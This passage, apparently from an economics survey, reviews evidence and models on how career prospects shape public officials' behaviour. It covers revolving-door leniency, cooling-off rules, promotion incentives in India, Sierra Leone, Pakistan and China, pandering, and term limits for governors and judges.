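An examiner might have come to admire a firm after seeing its good patent applications, and then looked for a job there. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this by looking at where examiners had studied, since people often look for work near their old university. Examiners who later left approved more applications from firms near their old university, while those who stayed did not. Examiners had chosen their universities before they saw any applications, so the quality of the applications can't have influenced that choice.

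The extra patents were also worse. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of quality. If examiners had granted these firms more patents because their inventions were better, the patents should have received more citations. Examiners also demanded fewer changes from future employers. The process adds an average of about 65 words of qualification to a patent's shortest independent claim, which limits what the patent covers. Examiners added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words when the applicant was a future employer.

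This is strong evidence of leniency, but the leniency doesn't require a secret agreement, since an examiner may simply avoid annoying someone she will soon ask for a job. The evidence also doesn't rule out that examiners try to impress employers with their skill. Excluding patents granted to their future employers, examiners who later left granted patents that received about 6–9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to conclude much from this, because the two groups of examiners may differ in other ways.

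Credit rating analysts are a private-sector parallel. They judge how likely a bond is to default, and the investment banks that sell the bonds often hire them. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings from 2000 to 2009. She measured accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later corrected each rating. An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate was 78% more likely to move to a prestigious investment bank than an average analyst rating similar products at the same time.

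Kempf also tried to separate effort from ability by comparing each analyst's work at times when the chance of a bank job was higher or lower. She used sudden changes in banks' demand for staff, and the departures of colleagues who had started in the same year but rated different products. Accuracy improved by 38–44% when the chance of a bank job rose by one standard deviation. This is better evidence for the skill motive than the SEC results, because an analyst's fixed ability can't explain changes in that analyst's accuracy.

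But analysts who were optimistic about one bank's deals were more likely to get a job at that bank, while general optimism brought no such advantage. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) likewise found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before switching jobs, but found no evidence that they did so for other firms. Analysts seem to behave like the regulator who inspects one of ten banks, building a good general reputation while protecting their chances with a particular employer.

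The parallel with government is imperfect. Analysts can build a reputation for accuracy because later corrections and defaults show who was right. But as in Leaver's model, outsiders may never learn whether a regulator was right to leave a company alone, while the company may know that it owes her a favour.

Agencies may also arrange favours on their officials' behalf, so an official could profit from favours she did not personally grant. Incerti's *How Firms, Bureaucrats, and Ministries Benefit from the Revolving Door* (2026) uses records of every former Japanese civil servant's first job after leaving government. High-ranking officials from the elite economic ministries were more likely to join companies, and those companies gained from hiring them. Incerti (2025) argues that ministries direct benefits in ways that keep their officials valuable to later employers.

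### Officials who turn down higher pay

Most of these studies could not identify the officials who wanted private jobs until those officials had left. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, looked for officials who were protecting their job prospects while still in government. For a year after leaving, senior US officials may not contact their former agency on behalf of a new employer or advise foreign entities. An official counts as senior once her basic salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. An official who might want to do such work can avoid the restrictions by earning slightly less than the threshold.

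In payroll records covering 22 million federal employees from 2004 to 2021, Kalmenovitz and colleagues found 33 agencies where unusually many salaries were just below the threshold. They estimate that 49% of staff in those agencies responded to the incentive, accepting about $6,400 a year less on average. The SEC was exempt from the restriction until 2013, and its salaries began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended, so the pattern is hard to explain as an accident of the pay scale.

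The officials who held back had earlier won more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues, but they accepted fewer promotions as they approached the threshold. They were also more likely to leave government and, if they left, to become lobbyists. They appear to be able people who want private jobs, and the two predictions differ on how such people behave.

Agencies with many such officials issued fewer rules and imposed less paperwork, but those agencies differ from others in many ways. The change at the SEC is a better test. After the restriction began to apply there, lawyers above the threshold, whose private-sector job prospects had worsened, took more enforcement actions. This supports the leniency prediction, because lawyers who had been strict mainly to impress future employers should have taken fewer.

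This result seems to conflict with deHaan and colleagues' finding that lawyers who joined specialist firms were tougher. Both could be true. A lawyer may show her skill in the cases she brings but be reluctant to bring many, and deHaan and colleagues could observe only cases the SEC had already filed. The change at the SEC could also have happened because lawyers who most wanted private jobs left before the restriction began, or because those above the threshold decided to stay and work for promotion instead.

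### What cooling-off rules change

A cooling-off rule makes former officials wait before they take certain jobs or contact their old agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments* lists several US rules, including a lifetime ban on representing a private party in a matter the official handled in government. Many of these rules restrict what former officials may do rather than where they may work. For a year after leaving, for example, a former senior SEC lawyer can't appear before the SEC, but she can join a firm that does and advise her colleagues behind the scenes.

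If a cooling-off rule makes a regulator wait a year before taking a job, and her discount factor is 0.9, the value of both a favour and a display of skill falls by 10%. In the example of the ten banks, her loss from being strict falls from $5,500 to $4,950, so she is still better off being lenient. The rule can change her choice only if it reduces the value of favours more than the value of skill, which may happen if contacts and gratitude fade faster than knowledge. If a year's wait reduced the inspected bank's penalty for strictness from $30,000 to $10,000, while the other banks valued her skill as much as before, she would gain slightly by being strict.

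A ban limited to the companies an official has recently regulated is more precise than a ban on the whole industry. Being strict would still raise the regulator's future salary by $5,000 if she were barred only from the bank she was inspecting, but not if she were barred from every bank. For the same reason, Kempf expects a broad ban to reduce analysts' effort more than one that covers only the companies they have recently rated. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, also favour a conditional restriction over closing the revolving door entirely, because it doesn't necessarily deprive skilled regulators of good careers.

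A targeted ban works less well for officials who deal with a whole industry. A patent examiner may handle applications from many of the law firms that could hire her. If the ban covered all of them, it would come close to a total ban. If it covered only a few, she could still favour the rest. A targeted ban is easier to apply to an SEC lawyer who works on one or two large cases, because it only has to cover the companies involved.

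Restrictions on later jobs may also change who applies to work in government. Some people accept a regulator's salary because they expect to earn more afterwards, so De Chiara and Schwarz warn that banning moves to industry could force agencies to pay more. Restrictions may most deter the people agencies already struggle to keep. Lucca and colleagues found that the median stay for banking regulators was six years, and that those with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than their colleagues. The share of recruits who stayed at least three years also fell, from about 88% of those who started in 1988 to 64% of those who started two decades later.

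By March 2025, 39 US states had adopted revolving-door restrictions, according to the Cato Institute's summary of *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2025). A required wait before lobbying makes elected office less attractive to new candidates, but it may also encourage incumbents to stay, because they have less to gain by leaving soon.

Many officials never take the kind of job these rules restrict. *Foot Out the Door* identified 692 lobbyists among more than 15,000 senior officials and political appointees of the George W. Bush and Obama administrations. These lobbyists made up about 6.5% of those who left government. Limits on later jobs also don't address sympathies that officials bring from earlier ones. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) cites research suggesting that the revolving door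 may expose heads of SEC divisions to cultural biases. However, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in case results between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and those who had not.

Direct evidence on the effects of restrictions is limited and mixed. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite earlier studies that found little effect on state utility commissioners but a significant effect on congressional staff. They also used their payroll results to simulate changes to the one-year federal ban. In the simulation, extending the ban to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of people willing to work for the government by 0.13%. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%.

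These effects are small partly because officials can avoid the ban by keeping their salaries below the threshold, and a longer ban would give them more reason to do so. Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest that better internal oversight of regulators might achieve more than a longer ban. If the few people whom a longer ban deterred were mostly experts with good private offers, the simulated 0.13% change in recruitment would understate the agency's loss of skill.

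## Do promotion prospects change what officials do?

An official who plans to stay in government has to impress her superiors rather than an outside employer. The career models predict that she works harder if effort does more to improve her chance of promotion or if promotion is worth more, and that she works less if promotion becomes impossible. They also predict that she shifts her effort toward tasks her superiors can see.

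The prospect of promotion motivates an official only to the extent that working harder raises her chance of getting it. Suppose promotion is worth $50,000 to her over the rest of her career, and hard work would raise her chance from 10% to 30%. Hard work is then worth $10,000 to her. It is worth nothing if she must retire before she qualifies, if her superior will promote a friend whatever she does, or if she is already certain of promotion.

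These predictions don't depend on why good results lead to promotion. If superiors promote people because good results suggest talent, the incentive is a career concern in Holmström's strict sense. But an agency could also promise the job to whoever gets the best results, regardless of perceived talent, in which case promotion is a prize and the incentive is explicit.

### Indian officials who joined too late to reach the top

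The Indian Administrative Service (IAS) runs the main departments of India's central and state governments. It recruits by competitive exam, which 465,882 people took in 2015 for 120 places. It rarely dismisses anyone, and officers must serve a fixed number of years before each promotion. The top grade requires at least 30 years' service. It pays 25% more on average than the grade below and brings a higher pension. Until 1998 officers retired at 58, so anyone who joined at 28 or later could not reach the top grade.

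Bertrand, Burgess and colleagues (2019), in *The Glittering Prizes*, tested whether these officers performed worse. IAS officers change posts every 16 months on average and there is no common measure of their output, so the researchers asked people who knew their work, including politicians, journalists, other officials, and leaders of business and civil society groups, to rate their effectiveness from 1 to 5. In 2012 and 2013 they collected 17,753 ratings of 1,472 officers in 14 states. They compared officers who had the same rater and had joined in the same state and year, and adjusted for differences in education, caste, work experience and exam marks.

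Among officers who joined before 1998, effectiveness ratings were on average 0.013 points lower for each additional year of age at joining. Officers who joined at 30 therefore scored about 0.1 points lower on average than those who joined at 22, a small gap equal to about 3% of the average rating.

In 1998 the government raised the retirement age to 60. People who joined at 28 or 29 could now reach the top grade, but those who joined at 30 or later still couldn't. If promotion prospects explain the gap in ratings, the change should have improved ratings only for the first group. Between earlier and post-1998 recruits, effectiveness ratings improved by 0.34 points more for those who joined at 28 or 29 than for younger entrants, and by 0.24 points more for those who joined at 30 or later. The second estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or 0.34. The contrast was clearer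 in overall ratings, where the improvements were 0.40 and 0.09. But honesty ratings improved more among those who still couldn't reach the top grade. The comparison by age therefore only partly supports the promotion explanation.

The officers who joined after 1998 may also have been different kinds of people, since better career prospects can improve performance by changing who applies. In *Do-gooders and go-getters*, a study of a new health job in Zambia, advertising the job's career prospects attracted recruits who made 29% more household visits.

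To deal with this problem, Bertrand and colleagues took officers who had joined before the reform and compared each officer's suspensions before and after 1998. Just under 1% of officers were under suspension in an average year. After the reform, the risk fell by an extra 0.18 percentage points for each additional year of age at entry. A change in recruits can't explain this, because the comparison follows the same officers. But suspensions are rare, which makes the estimate imprecise, and they are an imperfect measure of performance, since state politicians may suspend an officer for refusing to go along with their corruption.

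Another test compared officers who had joined at the same age. The IAS assigns recruits to states by a rule that makes the mix of ages in each state's intake close to random. Older colleagues retire first, so an officer with more younger colleagues faces more competition for the top jobs. Each additional younger colleague in an officer's intake lowered her effectiveness rating by 0.036 points. Younger colleagues could affect an officer in other ways, but the effect was weaker among officers who joined after the retirement age rose, as expected if competition was the cause.

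### Health workers in Sierra Leone

Unlike the Indian reform, which changed who could win promotion, an experiment in Sierra Leone changed what community health workers had to do to win it. These workers visit households to give basic care, mainly to pregnant women and young children. They earn 150,000 leones ($17.50) a month, and their supervisors earn 250,000. When a supervisor leaves, one of the workers in the same health unit gets the job. The head of the unit usually chose the replacement, and only 41% of workers said that their supervisor had been the best performer when promoted.

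In *Promotions and Productivity*, Deserranno, Kastrau and León-Ciliotta (2025) worked with the health ministry in 372 health units with 2,009 workers. In a random half of the units, district managers agreed to promote the best performer, judged by the number and length of visits that households reported to the researchers, and workers learned about the new rule by phone. Workers in the other units were reminded that promotion depended mainly on the unit head's opinion of them.

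Ten months later, households under the new rule reported an average of 8.2 visits in the previous six months, 22% more than the 6.7 reported under the old rule. The visits were also about 15% longer. Only nine supervisors' jobs had become vacant by then, so nearly all of the extra work was for promotions that hadn't yet happened.

The new rule had more effect on workers who had a better chance of promotion, or who expected it to come sooner or pay more:

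| Workers | Extra visits per household under the new rule |
|---|---|
| Among the top three performers in their unit | 2.3 |
| Ranked lower | 1.0 |
| Supervisor within five years of retirement | 3.5 |
| Supervisor further from retirement | 1.3 |
| Believed supervisors earned more than they do | 2.0 |
| Believed supervisors earned the true amount or less | 0.4 |

The difference between high-ranked and low-ranked workers is the most reliable of the three. The other two are in the same direction but could more easily be due to chance.

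Deserranno and colleagues also told a random half of the workers what supervisors earn. Those who had underestimated the figure learned that promotion paid more than they had thought. Under the new rule, they made 23% more visits than similar workers who weren't told, but under the old rule they made 27% fewer.

A simple career model would predict no change under the old rule, rather than a fall, if effort couldn't win promotion there. The researchers suggest that workers resented a large pay gap that had little to do with merit. Workers probably weren't spending their time trying to win favour with the head of the unit instead, because half of them had never spoken to the head, and those who learned about the pay gap reported no more contact than the others. The researchers hadn't planned to analyse these workers separately, because they had expected most workers to underestimate supervisors'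 pay. The fall is therefore weaker evidence than the overall increase of 22%.

If it is real, an agency that can't promote on performance may do better to follow a rigid rule, such as seniority, than to leave the choice to a superior. Promotion on performance also requires good measurement. The researchers surveyed households because government records often rely on workers' own inflated reports. An agency whose results nobody can measure, such as the State Department, couldn't promote people this way.

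### Tax inspectors in Pakistan

Where seniority decides promotion, a superior may still control where officials work. In the Pakistani province of Punjab, each property tax inspector covers an area called a circle, and about a third of inspectors change circles each year. Political influence often affects who goes where. Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2019), in *Making Moves Matter*, tested whether inspectors would collect more tax if good results earned them a choice of posting.

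One experiment divided 525 tax inspectors into groups of about ten. In a random half of the groups, inspectors were told that the best performer would choose his next circle first, the second-best would choose from what was left, and so on. Performance was measured by the growth in tax collected or in tax assessed. Inspectors had no reason to misstate their preferences, since each would get the circle he most preferred among those still available.

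The strength of the incentive depends on what an inspector's colleagues want. An inspector who prefers a circle that nobody else likes will get it without any effort, but he has to rank first if everyone wants the same one. The incentive is also weaker for an inspector who is far ahead of his colleagues or far behind them, because he can do little to change his rank. Khan and colleagues asked all the inspectors to rank the circles before the experiment and used a model to predict who would gain most from extra effort. Those inspectors did increase their revenue more.

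Revenue was about 5% higher under the scheme than in the other groups in the first year, and about 9% higher in the second. Khan and colleagues also express these effects as increases of 41% and 30% in the growth rate of revenue. In an earlier experiment in largely the same places, they had paid tax staff a share of the extra revenue, which raised revenue by about 9% on average. The choice of postings raised revenue by about as much in its second year, and the government paid no bonuses.

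The scheme may work less well as a permanent system. Inspectors who were in it two years in a row raised revenue no more than those in it once. They may have learned what their colleagues wanted and where they were likely to rank, which weakens the incentive for many. The risk of losing a circle they had just earned may also have discouraged them.

Tax circles differ in how easy it is to collect tax and in how much opportunity they offer for corruption. An inspector could work hard this year to win a place where he can take more bribes next year. In Punjab the best performers mostly chose larger circles, and the gain in revenue lasted after they had moved, so any harm from corruption doesn't seem to have cancelled it.

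### Working for the superior who decides

Rewarding what a superior can measure may lead officials to neglect the rest of their work. Deserranno and colleagues looked for this in Sierra Leone. Workers could have made more visits by keeping them short or choosing households that were easy to reach, but they did neither.

Better evidence of distortion comes from China. He, Wang and Zhang (2020) found that local officials tightened pollution control upstream of water-monitoring stations but not immediately downstream. Pollution released just below a station does as much harm as pollution released just above it but doesn't affect the station's reading, so an official whose promotion depends on the reading has no career reason to prevent it.

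Junior officials seldom have a number like this to improve, so they have to please whoever judges them. *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) studied this in two Chinese provinces. The experiment covered 3,785 recent graduates working in rural townships as clerks, teachers and nurses on two-year contracts. Most wanted a permanent post, which required a satisfactory evaluation. Each graduate had two supervisors, a Communist Party leader and an administrative leader, both of whom assigned work.

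For every graduate, the researchers randomly chose one of the two supervisors to write the evaluation. They told two-thirds of the graduates at the start of the year which supervisor it would be, and the rest found out only at the end. The researchers never told the supervisors.

Suppose an hour of work that both supervisors value adds 0.8 points to each one's opinion of a graduate. An hour on a task that only supervisor A values adds 1 point to A's opinion and nothing to B's. If she knows that A will evaluate her, she gains more from A's task. If A and B are equally likely to evaluate her, A's task adds only 0.5 points on average, so she gains more from the shared work.

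The results fit this reasoning. When graduates knew which supervisor would evaluate them, choosing one instead of the other raised the chosen supervisor's score relative to the other's by 0.31 points on a seven-point scale. When they didn't know, the choice made no clear difference. Graduates who knew also put more effort into the tasks their evaluator gave them and considered those tasks more important.

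Hiding the evaluator's identity improved their work as a whole. Colleagues, who had no say in promotion, rated these graduates 0.22 points higher, about as large as the difference between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. Their monthly pay was also 49 yuan (2.3%) higher. Basic pay was fixed, so the difference came from bonuses for things like attendance and overtime. Among nurses, the difference was about 116 yuan, equivalent to nearly six extra night shifts a month, though this estimate comes from only 193 people.

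About a quarter of the graduates dropped out of the study, mostly because they or their supervisors changed jobs. The rates were similar whether or not graduates knew who would evaluate them, so dropout probably doesn't explain the results. De Janvry and colleagues found only suggestive evidence of flattery and personal favours, such as collecting a supervisor's children from school, which they couldn't observe directly.

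### A prize for results or a judgment of talent?

All of these studies show officials responding to their prospects, but few of them test Holmström's explanation.

| Setting | What decided the reward | What the study tests |
|---|---|---|
| India | Years of service, then performance reviews and vacancies | The value of having a chance of promotion |
| Sierra Leone, new rule | Number and length of visits | An announced prize |
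| Sierra Leone, old rule | The opinion of the head of the unit | A career incentive with little visibility |
| Pakistan | Growth in tax collected or assessed | An announced prize |
| China, junior officials | One supervisor's opinion | An implicit incentive, close to a career concern |

Under the Punjab scheme, the inspector whose revenue grew fastest would choose his posting first, even if everyone considered him mediocre. Khan and colleagues contrast this scheme with Holmström's career concerns, which they think have limited power where seniority decides promotion.

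The old rule in Sierra Leone was closer to Holmström's model, since promotion depended on a superior's opinion of a worker. But the superior never saw the work, so effort could hardly improve that opinion, and Tirole's condition that performance be visible was not met. The experiment therefore shows that a prize for measured results motivates people more than an opinion they can hardly influence, but not that it would work better than the opinion of a superior who sees their work every day.

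The Indian evidence fits both explanations, because an officer who can't reach the top has less reason to work whether the top job is a prize or a sign of confidence in her ability. Bertrand and colleagues' model assumes that better performance makes promotion more likely, and it doesn't include learning about anyone's talent.

The stronger response of high-ranked workers in Sierra Leone doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either. In Holmström's basic model, effort doesn't depend on talent. But when workers compete for a single job, those close to winning it have the most to gain from extra effort, whether a formula or a superior's judgment picks the winner.

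The experiment with junior officials in China comes closest to testing career concerns in the strict sense. No formula decided their evaluations, and the results are consistent with signal jamming. In Holmström's equilibrium, supervisors would correctly allow for an official's efforts to impress them. But these supervisors didn't know whether they were the evaluator, so they couldn't tell how much of an official's effort was aimed at them. They would then have allowed for too little of it and scored her too highly. However, a supervisor may also give a high score out of gratitude for help with his own projects, even if he doesn't think the official is especially talented.

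A better test would change what superiors already know about an official's talent without changing the promotion rule. The IAS, for example, has exam and training marks for its recruits, and could give senior officers the marks of a random half of each intake. If promotion depends on judgments of talent, and the marks are a good guide to talent, the recruits in that half should work less than the others, like the lawyer whose entrance exam results were published. If promotion is simply a reward for results, both halves should work equally hard.

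## What changes when an official has no career at stake?

In the second year of Holmström's two-year model, the lawyer does no work because no later job depends on her results. Some real officials are in nearly the same position. US federal judges keep their posts for life, a governor in her last permitted term can't run again, and a civil servant with a secure post may have no promotion left to win. Yet such officials usually keep working. The Indian administrators who joined too late to reach the top grade, for example, got only slightly lower ratings than their colleagues. These officials must have some motive besides their careers, and what they do depends on that motive.

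### Choosing what is popular

In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole (2004) compare officials who face re-election, whom they call politicians, with officials who don't, whom they call judges. Their "judge" could also be a civil servant whose job is safe whatever she decides.

In their model, an official makes one decision in each of two years. She knows which option is best for the public, while voters only have an opinion about it. She may share the public's aims or have different ones, and voters can't tell which. Voters therefore try to infer her aims, whereas the market in Holmström's model tries to infer talent. She wants to leave a legacy by making the decision she prefers, and she enjoys being in office.

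Suppose an official values making her preferred decision at 100, and each year in office brings her another 50 in status and comfort. With a discount factor of 0.9, a second year is worth 0.9 × 150 = 135 today. If voters will re-elect her only if she chooses the popular option, she will choose it even when she knows it is wrong, because 135 is more than 100. Economists call this pandering. If office brought her no status or comfort, a second year would be worth only 0.9 × 100 = 90, and she would follow her own judgment.

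Suppose that the popular option is right 60% of the time and that 70% of officials share the public's aims. The table shows how often each arrangement leads to the right decision.

| Who decides | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 60% | 60% |
| A politician who panders | 60% | 70% |
| A judge | 70% | 70% |
| A politician who follows her own judgment | 70% | 74% |

A politician who panders serves the public no better than a referendum would in her first year and, with no election left to win, no better than a judge would in her second. In this case, the public would do better with a judge. If the popular option were right 80% of the time, a referendum would be better than either.

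Politicians are less likely to pander on matters that will decide how people remember them. If getting her way on whether to go to war is worth 200 to a politician, she won't give that up for a second year in office worth 135. Maskin and Tirole conclude that elected officials should make the most important decisions, unless voters know enough to decide for themselves.

The case for letting judges decide is stronger when a decision could badly harm a minority, since a politician needs only the majority's votes to stay in office. Maskin and Tirole read the US Constitution this way. It leaves most policy to elected officials but sends questions about constitutional rights to federal courts.

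They also cite evidence that elections change what officials do. People file more employment-discrimination cases in US states where judges face re-election, and household electricity prices are lower in states that elect their regulators. Neither fact shows that the elected officials were wrong. Prices might be lower because voters counteract the company complaints that, in Leaver's account, make regulators too generous.

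### The cost of an official nobody can remove

If the politician follows her own judgment, the second-year decision is right 74% of the time, because voters can replace her after the first year. If she makes the popular choice, their estimate of the chance that she shares their aims rises from 70% to 78%. If she makes the unpopular one, it falls to 61%, and they elect someone else. Voters sometimes dismiss an official who was right, but they are more likely to dismiss one with different aims. In general, if the popular option is right with probability p and a share c of officials have the public's aims, the chance of a right decision in the second year is c[c + 2p(1 − c)]. With a judge, it stays at c.

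Over a longer period, the power to remove officials may be worth much more than four percentage points. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, study voters who can replace politicians indefinitely. Some politicians always work hard, while others do so only to stay in office. When elections are too weak an incentive to keep the second kind working, voters eventually replace them all and settle on someone who always works hard. A country that appointed officials for life would have to choose such people the first time.

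Elections also work better when voters quickly learn whether a decision was right. The official for whom a second year is worth 135 makes the right decision in the first year, even if she has different aims, when there is more than a 74% chance that voters will find out before the election, because she would lose too much if caught. The public then gets the right decision every time in that year, compared with 70% of the time under a judge. Politicians can keep choosing the popular option every time only if that chance is below 13%.

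When learning the right answer takes work, though, a politician may prefer not to know. Suppose an official shares the public's aims and gets no status or comfort from office, so she wouldn't pander if she already knew what was right. Investigating takes effort equivalent to a loss of 10, and there is a 40% chance that the popular option is wrong. A judge who discovers that it is wrong gains 100 by choosing the other option, so investigating is worth 40 to her, more than the effort. A politician also gains 100 but loses a second year in office worth 81, after subtracting the effort of investigating again. Her net gain is only 19, and a 40% chance of that is worth 7.6. That is less than 10, so she chooses the popular option without investigating. For this reason, Maskin and Tirole favour judges or appointed officials for technical decisions.

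Job security may not be the only remedy. Liu's *Constraining to Motivate* considers an official who can do nothing, make a moderate reform or make a radical one. Moderate reform is the safe choice for her career, so she may choose it without studying the problem. If her superior rules out doing nothing, moderate reform becomes the timid choice and no longer protects her, which can make studying the problem worthwhile. Suppose that moderate reform is right 60% of the time and each alternative 20%. For one set of stakes, an official with all three options will investigate if the effort required is at most 0.8, and one with no career at stake will do so up to 1.0. With doing nothing ruled out, the official with a career may investigate up to 1.2. But the model has more than one equilibrium at the higher levels of effort, so she may also carry on as before.

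Career concerns can also help when officials have to carry out their decisions. In *Motivating Careerists* (Liu, 2026), an official who wants to keep her post can work harder on a reform than one with no career at stake. This can happen when her superior sees whether the reform succeeded but not how much effort she made, because success then improves both the policy and her chances of keeping the post.

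### Two kinds of career

An unelected official may still have a career at stake. For example, other economists and future employers judge a central bank head's work. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2007) ask which tasks suit such a bureaucrat and which suit a politician.

Their model uses Holmström's sum of talent, effort and luck. The bureaucrat wants people to think her as talented as possible, so every improvement in her results is worth something to her. The politician wants only to do well enough for re-election. If both the value of office and the market value of a unit of talent equal 1, and neither official discounts the future, their effort satisfies:

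bureaucrat: marginal cost of effort = σθ²/(σθ² + σε²)

politician: marginal cost of effort = 1/√(2π(σθ² + σε²))

As before, σθ² is the variance of talent and σε² is the variance of luck, while π is the usual constant, about 3.14. The table assumes that the variance of luck is 1 and that marginal cost equals effort.

| Variance of talent | Bureaucrat's effort | Politician's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
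| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

When talent varies widely, good results are better evidence of it, so the bureaucrat works harder to produce them. But the politician's re-election then depends more on whether she happens to be talented and less on how hard she tries. Alesina and Tabellini therefore assign bureaucrats difficult technical tasks, such as setting interest rates, and assign politicians tasks that almost anyone could do with enough effort. More luck reduces the effort of both, so it doesn't determine which of them should get a task. The exact figures in the table don't determine this either, since doubling the value of office would double the politician's effort.

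Foreign policy fits this rule badly. It is difficult and officials' ability at it probably varies a great deal, yet it is usually left to politicians. Alesina and Tabellini acknowledge this and suggest that other considerations, such as how hard it is to write clear instructions for a bureaucrat, may explain why politicians run it.

Their model also gives a reason not to let politicians divide up money. Suppose there are three voters, and a politician gives half of the budget to each of two of them. Those two don't know whether a challenger would include them, so each expects a third of the challenger's budget on average. They will re-elect her even if her total is only two-thirds of what a challenger would produce, so she can work less. A bureaucrat gains nothing by favouring a majority, because her reputation depends on the total. Voters might prefer a bureaucrat if they could trust her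 to divide the money fairly, but politicians have good reason to keep the task for themselves.

Alesina and Tabellini's bureaucrat, unlike Maskin and Tirole's judge, does not care about the decision itself. She would make no effort if nobody's opinion could affect her, whereas the judge does her best work in that position.

### Why a government might want weak incentives

Weak career incentives may be useful when people can improve their reputations in wasteful ways. Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian (2004), in *Incentives in Markets, Firms and Governments*, give the example of a teacher who can help pupils understand a subject or drill them for the test. Parents want their children to learn, but they see only test scores, which both activities raise. The more the teacher's future depends on those scores, the more of both she does.

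Suppose that teaching and drilling each raise test scores by twice the square root of the effort put into that activity, but that drilling adds nothing to learning. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the market attributes half of any surprise to talent, an extra point on the test is worth 0.82 to a teacher who sells her services directly to parents, the same figure as in Holmström's model of changing talent.

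| Value of an extra point to the teacher | Effort on teaching | Effort on drilling | Gain in scores | Gain in learning | Learning minus all effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.30 |

The stronger incentive produces more learning, but the burden of the extra effort, half of which goes into drilling, outweighs the benefit of the added learning. The best incentive strength is 0.5. Having no incentive is worse than either, at least for teachers who care only about their pay and their effort.

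A private school could weaken teachers' incentive to raise test scores by publishing only the average score of a team of teachers, so that outsiders couldn't tell who had done well. But the school's owner can often see individual results, and will be tempted to secretly reward teachers with high scores to make the school look better. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a government can resist this temptation more easily. If scores don't affect what voters think of the education minister, she has no reason to push teachers to raise them. Even if scores do affect voters' opinion of her, voters can't compare a national school system with a rival that took the same test, so they won't know whether high scores reflect good schools or easy questions.

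A minister may also lose office for reasons unrelated to schools, such as a scandal. If the chance of this is 30% each year, her discount factor is effectively 0.63 instead of 0.9. The incentive she passes on to teachers is then 0.46, close to the best level. If her position were much less secure, the incentive would be too weak.

There is fairly good evidence that strong incentives distort teaching. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a randomized trial in rural Kenya that rewarded teachers for their pupils' test scores. Scores rose and teachers held more sessions to prepare for tests, but they didn't attend more often or set more homework, and the pupils' gains disappeared after the programme ended. In Chicago, stronger incentives raised scores on the tests that counted without comparable gains on other state exams, and more teachers cheated. Teachers in both places were responding to explicit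 rewards and penalties, so these results are only indirect evidence about career concerns. They also don't show that governments run schools to keep incentives weak. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that many other factors determine what governments do.

### Governors who can't run again

Term limits let researchers compare politicians who can run for re-election with those who can't. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, studied US governors from 1950 to 1986. They found that taxes and spending per person were higher under Democratic governors in their last permitted term. When Besley and Case added data up to the mid-1990s in a later paper, the difference had gradually disappeared, and they suspected that they had left something out.

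*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) offers a likely explanation. In the 1950s, most governors who couldn't run again were in their first and only term. Many states later allowed a second term, so by the 1990s most such governors had already won re-election once. These later governors had no more reason to impress voters than the earlier ones, but voters had already removed some of the worst performers, and those who remained had four more years' experience.

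Alt and colleagues separated these effects using 14 states that went from allowing governors one term to allowing two. The table compares other governors with those in their first and only term, between 1950 and 2000 (starting in 1973 for borrowing costs).

| Outcome | First term, can run again | Second and last term |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per person | About 5% lower | About 4% lower |
| Taxes per person | About 4% lower | About 3% lower |
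| Interest on state borrowing | 0.06 points lower | 0.07 points lower |
| Annual economic growth | 0.7 points higher | 0.5 points higher (could be chance) |

The first column shows the effect of being able to run for re-election, since both groups are in their first term. The second shows the effect of having been re-elected, since neither group can run again. The two effects are about the same size, which explains why they eventually cancelled out in the earlier studies.

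Lower taxes and spending are good results only if voters want a smaller government, but lower borrowing costs and faster growth are harder to dispute. States might have changed their rules because they had an unusually good governor. Alt and colleagues tested for this by leaving out the governors who were in office when the rules changed, and the results held or became stronger.

Smart and Sturm, in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, argue that a two-term limit may help voters during a politician's first term. A politician who can serve only one more term has less to gain from re-election, so she is more likely to follow her own preferences. Voters then learn her preferences and can vote her out if they disagree.

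### Judges who face less electoral pressure

Evidence from US state supreme courts points the other way. Ash and MacLeod (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Public Service*, analysed about 388,000 majority opinions written between 1947 and 1994. Most of these judges must win elections to keep their posts, but very few are promoted, so re-election is the main way their careers could affect their work. Ash and MacLeod compared the same judges in the ten years before and after their state changed its rules.

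When states lengthened judges' terms, judges wrote about as many opinions as before, but they cited more earlier cases, and later judges cited those opinions more often. If judges worked hard mainly to keep their posts, longer terms should have made them lazier. Their work also improved when states replaced contested nonpartisan elections with a vote on whether to keep the sitting judge. They dissented more often too, which suggests that they felt freer to disagree.

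Ash and MacLeod think the judges used the time they saved on campaigning to write better opinions. Seeking re-election took time away from these judges' work, while a governor may have to do her work well to be re-elected. So the improvement doesn't show that judges would work equally hard if impressing voters took no time.

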